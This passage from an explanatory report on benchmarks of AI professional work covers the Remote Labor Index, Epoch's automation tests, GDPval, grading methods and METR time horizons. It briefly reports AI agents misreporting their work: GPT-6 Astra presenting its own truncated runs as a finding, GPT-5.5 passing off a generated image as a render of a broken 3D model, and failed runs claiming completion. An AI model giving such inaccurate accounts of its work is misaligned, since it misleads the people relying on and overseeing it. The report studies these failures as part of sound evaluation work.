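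But almost three quarters of Claude's earnings came from choosing proposals, and no client would pay a freelancer the full price of a job for picking someone else's plan. Weighting jobs by price also lets a few large ones dominate the total, since the $32,000 feature counts for as much as 640 of the smallest fixes. The total isn't a forecast of income either, because clients would soon stop paying the old prices if a model could do these jobs for a few dollars each. All the jobs came from one company, whose code is public, so some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data.

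### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data for training and testing models, extended the same idea beyond software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, each with a client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the finished product a professional delivered. The researchers hired 358 Upwork freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They also commissioned a few pieces and got permission to use some work they found online.

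The professionals reported each project's completion time and cost, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. A random sample of Upwork jobs had similar completion times, so the projects resemble the market they came from, at least in length.

The projects resemble freelance work less closely in content. Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories, and the researchers ruled out 21 of them before collecting any projects. Some of these involve physical work, such as local photography, and others take months to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. The researchers also excluded back-end programming, which handles the parts of a website that users never see, because graders could not easily inspect it in a web browser. They then dropped projects that required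 talking to people or produced files their grading platform couldn't display. The final set covers 23 categories, with a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video and audio.

Excluding back-end work probably lowers the score, because models are good at programming, while excluding work that requires conversations with a client probably raises it. Mazeika and colleagues call the resulting set "highly representative" of remote knowledge work, which seems too strong, since it covers about a third of one website's categories.

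The main measure is the *automation rate*, the share of projects on which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. They ask whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional, so graders judge each project as a whole and write down their reasons. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which version is the professional's.

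Two graders of the same project agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading because nearly every project failed. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them. The professional's score is 100% by definition, since the professional's finished project is the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief would surely disappoint some clients too.

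The researchers published only ten of the projects to keep the rest out of training data, which makes the benchmark hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks made by others, rates it "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. That agent was Manus, a commercial product that works through tasks on its own computer. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best rate of 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240.

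| Agent | Projects automated | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

With so few successes, small differences between models are unreliable. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are five projects apart, and a different sample of projects could easily reverse their order. Fable 5's lead is probably too large to be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval still runs from about 12% to 21%.

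Some press reports gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. A rate of 16.1% would then mean 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all of the remaining 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The 15.8% figure fits a completed run in which it succeeded on three of them.

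The best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Many of the projects require an agent to operate graphical programs by looking at the screen and clicking, and models have improved at this since July. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes.

### A ring and a bathroom

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring. The original had an emerald-cut stone, a long rectangle with cropped corners, and the client wanted a marquise cut, a narrow oval with pointed ends. The freelancer received a photograph and a table of measurements, and had to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

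Scale AI describes an agent that, given a ring project of this kind in 2025, ignored the photograph and submitted two amateurish pictures from an image generator, each showing a different ring. By July 2026, Fable 5 could produce a 3D model and pictures that resembled what the client had asked for. The Center for AI Safety still judged the ring unprofessional because the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. A customer might not notice this in a picture, but a jeweller would have to redo the prongs before making the ring.

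The failure in a bathroom redesign project was harder to spot. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the new room. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block with no surface detail, which someone would discover only by opening the model.

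Scale AI sorted hundreds of failed submissions from the first round by type of fault. The shares add up to more than 100% because many submissions had several faults.

| Fault | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Quality below what a client would accept | 45.6% |
| Incomplete or malformed work, such as a video cut short | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Parts that don't match each other | 14.8% |

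Better software and a final check could prevent many of the incomplete and corrupt files. Poor quality is harder to fix, because the agent has to see that the prongs are wrong and know what good ones look like. The few successes in 2025 were mostly logos, sound effects and reports, which an agent can create from a short description. Agents did worse when they had to edit existing work or follow a precise brief with many steps.

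The six projects Manus completed had also cost an average of only $287, less than half the average for the whole set. They made up 2.5% of the projects but 1.2% of the total value, or $1,720 out of $143,991.

### How much of the rise came from the setup

Between October and July, the models improved and the researchers also put more effort into elicitation. Early runs had a one-hour limit and lacked software that some projects needed. An agent can't model a ring without a 3D program, so a failure under those conditions is weak evidence about the model's ability.

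For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work, GIMP for images and Kdenlive for video. Projects that needed heavy computing also got a powerful graphics processor. The models ran in their makers' coding software, Claude Code or Codex, with an added tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. Each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word.

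The researchers also added a second agent as a critic, because they had found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The critic opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work, and the two continue until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. Looking at its own pages had also helped GPT-5 on GDPval. But a critic can only help with faults it can see. When the researchers had an AI agent judge finished projects, it accepted two to three times as many as people did, so the critic probably approves some poor work too.

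The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improved results, but gives no figure. Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup would show how much the setup adds. Without that run, the published rates allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same programs, time limit and critic, and Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher. That is more than half of the total rise of 13.3 points since October 2025. The other 5.8 points are the gap between Manus and Opus 4.8, which reflects both better models and a better setup. Even if the setup accounted for all 5.8 points, that would be about 44% of the rise.

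This is only a rough upper limit, because a good setup may help a strong model more than a weak one. An agent gains nothing from having 24 hours if it submits its work after 30 minutes, or from a critic's advice that it can't follow. Fable 5's larger budget may also have allowed more attempts, although the researchers raised the budget only to make up for the model's higher price. The setup probably explains less than half of the rise, and perhaps much less.

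The right setup depends on the question. To find out what AI can do, testers should use the strongest setup available, since a weak one gives too low an answer. Measuring how fast models are improving requires the same setup throughout, and the 2.5% and 15.8% results came from different ones. A small business that types its request into a chatbot may get worse results than either.

### What a finished project costs

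Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of savings, which they call *autoflation*. It is the fall in the cost of completing all 240 projects when a client uses the cheapest successful method for each one:

$$\text{autoflation}=1-\frac{\sum_i \min(H_i, A_i)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

Here $H_i$ is what the professional charged for project $i$, and $A_i$ is the cost of the cheapest AI that completes it. If every AI fails, $A_i$ is infinite and the client pays the professional. With Manus as the only AI, autoflation could be at most 1.2%, even if Manus were free.

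The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a client gives all 240 projects to Fable 5, which spends its full budget of $150 on each. The client pays $36,000 for 38 usable projects, or about $950 each, compared with the $633 a professional would have charged on average. The actual cost would be lower, because the researchers set the limit so that most projects would stay under it. But the client would also have to inspect all 240 projects to find the 38 good ones.

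A client who knew in advance which projects Fable 5 would complete successfully could give it only those, and would pay at most $150 for each. Much of the value of an agent with a low automation rate therefore depends on how well its user can predict where it will succeed. A first-time client can't predict this, but a graphic designer who has tried the model on 50 logos and 50 brochures may be able to do so quite well.

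### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI began using its staff's regular assignments as a test of AI in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do his job. The agents failed every task. Epoch AI presented the attempt as a method that other people could copy by choosing tasks they do regularly, seeing how well AI does them and repeating the test as models improve.

In October, Epoch AI published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the design in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

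Staff at Epoch AI marked the work against rubrics that set out what they expect from a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because only a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand over the task. If an employee had submitted any of this work, a manager would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

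A score of 65% also doesn't mean that two thirds of the work is done, because the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A report like this might meet most of a rubric's requirements, with a clear question, a working program and tidy charts, but its main conclusion would be wrong. Someone would have to find the faulty limit, run the experiment again and rewrite the report.

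Models did best on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer a standard from examples. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a staff designer made a simple one. Models with publicly available weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing such tasks makes the average harder to interpret over time. If all tasks counted equally, keeping the chart as a twelfth task with a score of 100% would have raised the average from 65% to about 68%. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the score could stay level for years while staff hand over more of their work,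 so the number of tasks removed may turn out to be the better measure.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees.

The people who marked this work know exactly what they need from it, which is rare in a benchmark. But 11 tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and a firm with looser standards or more routine work might be able to delegate more.

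### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the expert in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons and 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. For GPT-5.2, the figures were about 71% and 2.5%. Depending on which benchmark they saw, readers might expect mass unemployment or think the models were nearly useless.

The two benchmarks' results are much closer on progress. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 2.4 to 5.6 on GDPval, a factor of 2.3, and from 0.026 to 0.067 on the Remote Labor Index, a factor of 2.6. Similar factors would be expected if both tests measured roughly the same improvement and one was far harder. The match may be partly luck, because the index figures come from six successes for GPT-5.2 and 15 for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 had the better setup.

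GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ less in their marking rules than in their scores, so stricter marking is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Both count a tie with the professional as a success. GDPval is harsher in one way, because acceptable work still loses if the grader prefers the expert's version, while the Remote Labor Index asks whether a client would accept the result. Graders for the Remote Labor Index know which version came from the AI, which may make them look harder for faults. That bias could turn some close decisions against a model, but it can't explain failures such as empty folders and mismatched rings.

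Having more parts that can go wrong probably doesn't explain the low success rate on whole projects by itself. If a project consisted of separate pieces and GPT-5.5 had an 84.9% chance of getting each one right, the project would need about 17 pieces to bring the chance of completing it down to 6%. Few projects have that many. The ring had three, a model and two sets of pictures. The success rate on the index also doesn't fall as projects get longer, as we would expect if errors accumulated.

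The kind of work seems to matter most. Most GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets or slides, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Many projects in the index require a 3D object, video or audio, and the agent has to operate graphical software and judge the result by eye or ear. Mazeika and colleagues similarly describe GDPval as covering writing, web search and administrative tasks common to many professions. They conclude that it shows how AI could assist workers but can't measure the automation of whole projects.

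Epoch AI's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Its tasks are mostly research, writing, charts and code, much closer to GDPval's than to jewellery design, and it tested stronger models than GPT-5.5. The models still didn't produce work that Epoch would accept from an employee. Epoch's tasks leave more for the model to decide, such as which experiment is worth running or what to leave out of a chart. Its staff also compare the work with their own requirements, whereas a GDPval grader compares it with one expert's attempt, which may have faults too.

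Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the two benchmarks' grading rules. Graders could judge whether a client would accept GPT-5.5's GDPval work without changes, and compare versions of Remote Labor Index projects without knowing which was the professional's. If the gap stayed as wide, it would come from the work itself. Neither 84.9% nor 6.3% is a usable estimate for the law partner, whose memos are text but have to be right before they reach a client.

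## Graders and their errors

Researchers have four main ways to mark professional work. They can run automatic tests on it, check it against a rubric, ask experts to compare it with a professional's version, or have an AI model judge it. Many benchmarks combine two of these, usually by having a model apply a rubric that people wrote. The cost per judgment ranges from almost nothing to more than $80, and each method misses different faults.

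### Automatic tests

Automatic tests are the cheapest way to mark software because, once they exist, anyone can use them to mark another model quickly and without human help. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the benchmark runs tests that came with the human developer's solution.

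But the tests check only what the program does. A project's maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, also want code that others can read and extend. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and it passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. They estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

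That study was small, and its reviewers didn't work on the projects. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores.

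Dividing by 0.68 is right if maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the adjusted rates are too high. On the other hand, the agents had one attempt each, while a human developer would get comments and try again. Some rejections were for style, which better instructions might fix. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for the models of late 2026.

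Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspect, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

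### Rubrics

Few professions have an equivalent of software tests, so benchmark makers write rubrics instead. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by doctors, that add or subtract points. Having doctors write the criteria is expensive, but they do it only once. A model, GPT-4.1, then checks each answer against the criteria.

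OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading decisions with doctors' and reported a macro F1 of 0.709. An F1 score combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for "not met", which makes it stricter than plain agreement. Doctors judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so a grader that approved everything would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

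Doctors also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed among themselves, with both rates between 55% and 75%. The doctors gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, usually two per case, and split on 22.5% of the cases, mainly over borderline answers. Replacing the strictest or most lenient doctors would hardly help, because differences between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark makers could therefore reduce disagreement a little by giving graders the missing facts.

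The check on GPT-4.1 covers only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, whereas most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. *MeditronFO* (2026) used another grader, Gemma-4-31B. On the general criteria, Gemma agreed with doctors slightly more than doctors agreed with each other (0.698 against 0.672), but it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria for single conversations. Because a grader can pass the check and still give different scores from GPT-4.1, HealthBench results are comparable only when the same model graded them.

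A bigger weakness is that a rubric can't penalise a mistake its writers didn't foresee. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took a model's answers to HealthBench questions and had another model insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose. Twelve clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The most common result was no change in the rubric score. Counting ties as half, the rubric favoured the original answer about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In one example, an answer with a hundred times the safe dose scored about the same as the answer with the safe dose.

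Errors in doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest to detect, although the clinicians agreed that these errors mattered. Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error. This caught 91% of the invented evidence, but the grader also marked real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. They then tried a program that searched the web to check each claim. In pairs the rubric had scored equally, the program flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

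### Partial credit

Rubric scores usually give credit for each requirement met, which can make unfinished work look nearly finished. Suppose a legal memo has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but the chance that a memo meets all of them is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

Almost two thirds of the memos would need correcting. To produce a complete memo 90% of the time, the model would have to meet each requirement 99.5% of the time.

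Treating failures as independent is a simplification, because they tend to occur together. A model that overlooks a spreadsheet will miss every requirement that depends on it, and some memos are harder than others. An average score of 95% could mean that 5% of the memos miss every requirement and the rest are perfect, or, at the other extreme, that every memo misses exactly one requirement and none is complete.

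*FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work such as simulating molecules and analysing measurements, shows something close to the even spread. On its six electrochemistry tasks, the best average score was 94.9 out of 100, but no model completed any of them. Across all 97 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.9 and completed 20.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the data company Surge AI in which failures clustered much more. Its tasks come from health care and finance, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. A typical health care task has about 48. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of health care attempts. If its success on each of 48 criteria were independent of the others, that pass rate would imply a 97% chance of meeting each one, and nearly every attempt would come close to passing.

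| Criteria met by Claude Opus 5.5, health care | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| All, or all but one | 60% | 37.8% |
| At least 90% | 99% | 62.4% |

More than a third of the attempts missed over a tenth of the criteria, so a hospital could not assume that a failed attempt needed only a small correction.

Requiring work to meet every criterion magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails one criterion in 100, perfect work graded on 48 criteria passes only 62% of the time. But a lower threshold can pass work that contains a serious mistake. In one finance task, an investment fund's reports overstate a holding by about $25.7 million because someone entered a price in South African cents as rand. The model should advise against sending the reports until the price is corrected. Finley and colleagues point out that a model could find the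 error, advise sending the reports before the price is corrected, and still meet 19 of the 20 criteria. It would pass at a threshold of 95%.

*KWBench* (2026) deals with this by making some criteria mandatory. Work that fails any of them scores zero, and work that meets them all scores at least 0.40, with more for desirable extras. This seems better than a plain average or a demand for perfection, as long as the experts choose the right criteria. The law partner would give work a zero for citing an overturned case, but not for an awkward heading.

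The choice of passing threshold can change the reported pass rate more than a new model does. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, 53.9% of runs pass if the required score is 75%, 31.7% if it is 85%, and 7.4% if it is 95%. The ranking of the systems changes much less. A buyer who doesn't know the threshold therefore learns little from a pass rate.

### Expert comparison

An expert who reads the whole piece of work can notice faults that a rubric leaves out, but expert review is also the most expensive grading method. An average review on GDPval takes 109 minutes, which costs $86 at typical wages. At that price, nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks would cost about $170,000 per model, though graders are probably faster when they see a task again.

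Even at that price, the experts often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the expert's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$ on the same work,

$$\text{agreement}=1-|H_1-H_2|$$

so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The average between experts was 70.8%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who chose winners by tossing coins would reach 50%.

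Random grading errors pull win rates toward 50%, which makes strong models look weaker than they are and weak models look stronger. Suppose a model should win 90% of its comparisons, but graders reverse one verdict in five at random. It will win 74%, because the errors turn 18% of its comparisons from wins into losses and only 2% from losses into wins. A model that should win 10% will win 26%.

Other grading errors favour one kind of work. Experts may reward polish, because they notice an ugly slide immediately but need time to find a wrong formula in a spreadsheet. In GDPval's first round, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first and was strongest on layout and design, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The graders weren't necessarily wrong, since good layout is part of making slides, though it matters less in a legal memo. Length can also mislead graders, because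 a long memo looks thorough and is more likely to mention what they hoped to see. Researchers could measure both effects by giving graders the same content in plain and polished versions, or with and without padding.

Grading on the Remote Labor Index was much quicker, at 11.4 minutes per judgment, partly because graders could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expect judgments to take longer and graders to agree less often as AI work improves. The drop in agreement could be large. Their graders agreed 94.4% of the time when comparing AI work with a professional's, but only 56.9% of the time when choosing between two AI versions or calling them equal, where chance would give 33%.

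### A model as judge

With costs like these, benchmark makers would like a model to do the grading. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin. It did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favour their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access and handling non-speech audio poorly.

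The Center for AI Safety built a more capable judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that could open the files in real applications. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human graders' 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Projects passed by people | Projects passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 (6.3%) | 43 of 240 (17.9%) |
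| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 (8.3%) | 45 of 240 (18.8%) |

The judge passed 43 GPT-5.5 projects, but at least 28 of them were failures. The judge still ranked the models nearly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so its results could show which models were better but not how many projects they could do.

Matching the overall rate on older models was a weak test of the judge, because it could pass the right number of projects while choosing the wrong ones. The older models' failures were probably also easier to recognise, because many of their files were missing or broken. A newer model's failure may look finished until someone inspects it closely. For example, GPT-5.5's bathroom picture came from an image generator, and a judge that can't open the 3D file and inspect the model will accept it. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge has the same weaknesses as the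 agents it marks.

Grading is easier in DAYJOB because most of its tasks involve documents and spreadsheets. The judge works on the same computer the agent used, opens the finished files, recalculates figures and cites evidence for each verdict. It is instructed not to accept the agent's description of a file as evidence. This rule is sensible because in FrontierChallenge, 75.5% of the failed runs in one widely used scaffold ended with a claim that the work was complete. The DAYJOB judge may spend 90 seconds on each criterion, or more than an hour on a typical task.

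Both benchmarks used a judge from the same company as a top-scoring model. Claude Opus 4.8 marked DAYJOB, where Claude Opus 5.5 came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged some of the criteria in FrontierChallenge, where it also tied for first. Those models may have been the best, but re-marking a sample with another company's model would help rule out favouritism.

### Better grading

Using several graders helps most when their mistakes are independent. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make, such as judging a design from its picture without opening the file. To avoid that mistake, graders need the right software and enough time to use it.

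Mazeika and colleagues had three people judge each project. The graders wrote down their reasons, so someone else could check whether they had rejected a video because it was cut short or just because they disliked its colours. Graders had to judge as a reasonable client would, not by their own taste, and to forgive a minor flaw in the AI's version if the professional's version had a similar one. The researchers checked every project that graders had passed, since a few wrong passes would have greatly inflated a pass rate of 2.5%. They also checked 50 random comparisons for good work that graders had wrongly failed, and found none.

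An AI judge could reduce the amount of grading people have to do, while leaving the final decisions to them. People could review the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed and a random sample of the 197 it rejected. If the sample contained almost no work that clients would accept, they would have a reliable automation rate without grading all 240. If it contained several acceptable projects, the judge's rejections would be unreliable, and people would have to grade the rest themselves.

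## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are and how strictly the grader marks them. If one model completes 16% of freelance projects and another meets 65% of Epoch AI's requirements, a reader can't tell which model is better. METR has tried to address this problem with the *time horizon*, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

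### Fitting the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as saying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. A person needs about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster.

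The researchers first timed skilled people doing the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Each model then attempts every task several times, typically eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

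In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a curve of the same shape but estimates difficulty from AI models' scores, whereas METR measures it by the time people take.

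Suppose a model attempts three tasks eight times each, with these invented results:

| Time a person needs | Passes | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 of 8 | 7 |
| 2 hours | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 1 of 8 | 1/7 |

Each task is eight times as long as the one before and has one-seventh the odds of success, so the slope is $\log 7/\log 8$, or about 0.94. The curve crosses 50% at two hours and 80% at about 27 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

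### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

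Even on tasks near its horizon, a model tends to either always succeed or always fail at a given task, rather than having an even chance at each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same consistency across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. If a model has failed at one of the law partner's research requests, running it again will often waste money.

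A time horizon doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can do. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, because METR's test tasks come from a few technical fields, have clear instructions and don't require knowledge of the employer.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their chart of this trend became one of the most widely shared in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

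| Model | Date of measurement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, harder tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's inventors. By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. It released a larger set in January 2026, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called that set nearly saturated within weeks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

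The update of 20 November 2026 added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually did at least as well as the skilled people who attempted them.

The horizon grew from 50 minutes to 27 hours in about 20 months, which is five doublings, or about one every four months. At the old rate of one every seven months, it would now be only about six hours. If the new rate continued, models would reach a month of work (167 hours) around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had extended the earlier trend and put that date between late 2028 and early 2031. The comparison between the two ends of the table is rough because the tasks changed, but that change can hardly account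 for a difference this large.

METR's update also included work that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

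The philosophy result is the more informative of the two because it includes a human comparison. The other result does not, and a new employee's first ideas for an evaluation might also have struck METR's staff as useless. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score work too, but there is good reason to expect them to do better on tasks that can be scored automatically. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works best when a computer can check the answer, and METR's automatically scored tasks also need answers of that kind. A time horizon therefore measures models on the kind of work that their training improves most easily. Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised the reading of GPT-4's exam scores in 2023, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised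 that models fell short on them.

### Where longer work isn't harder

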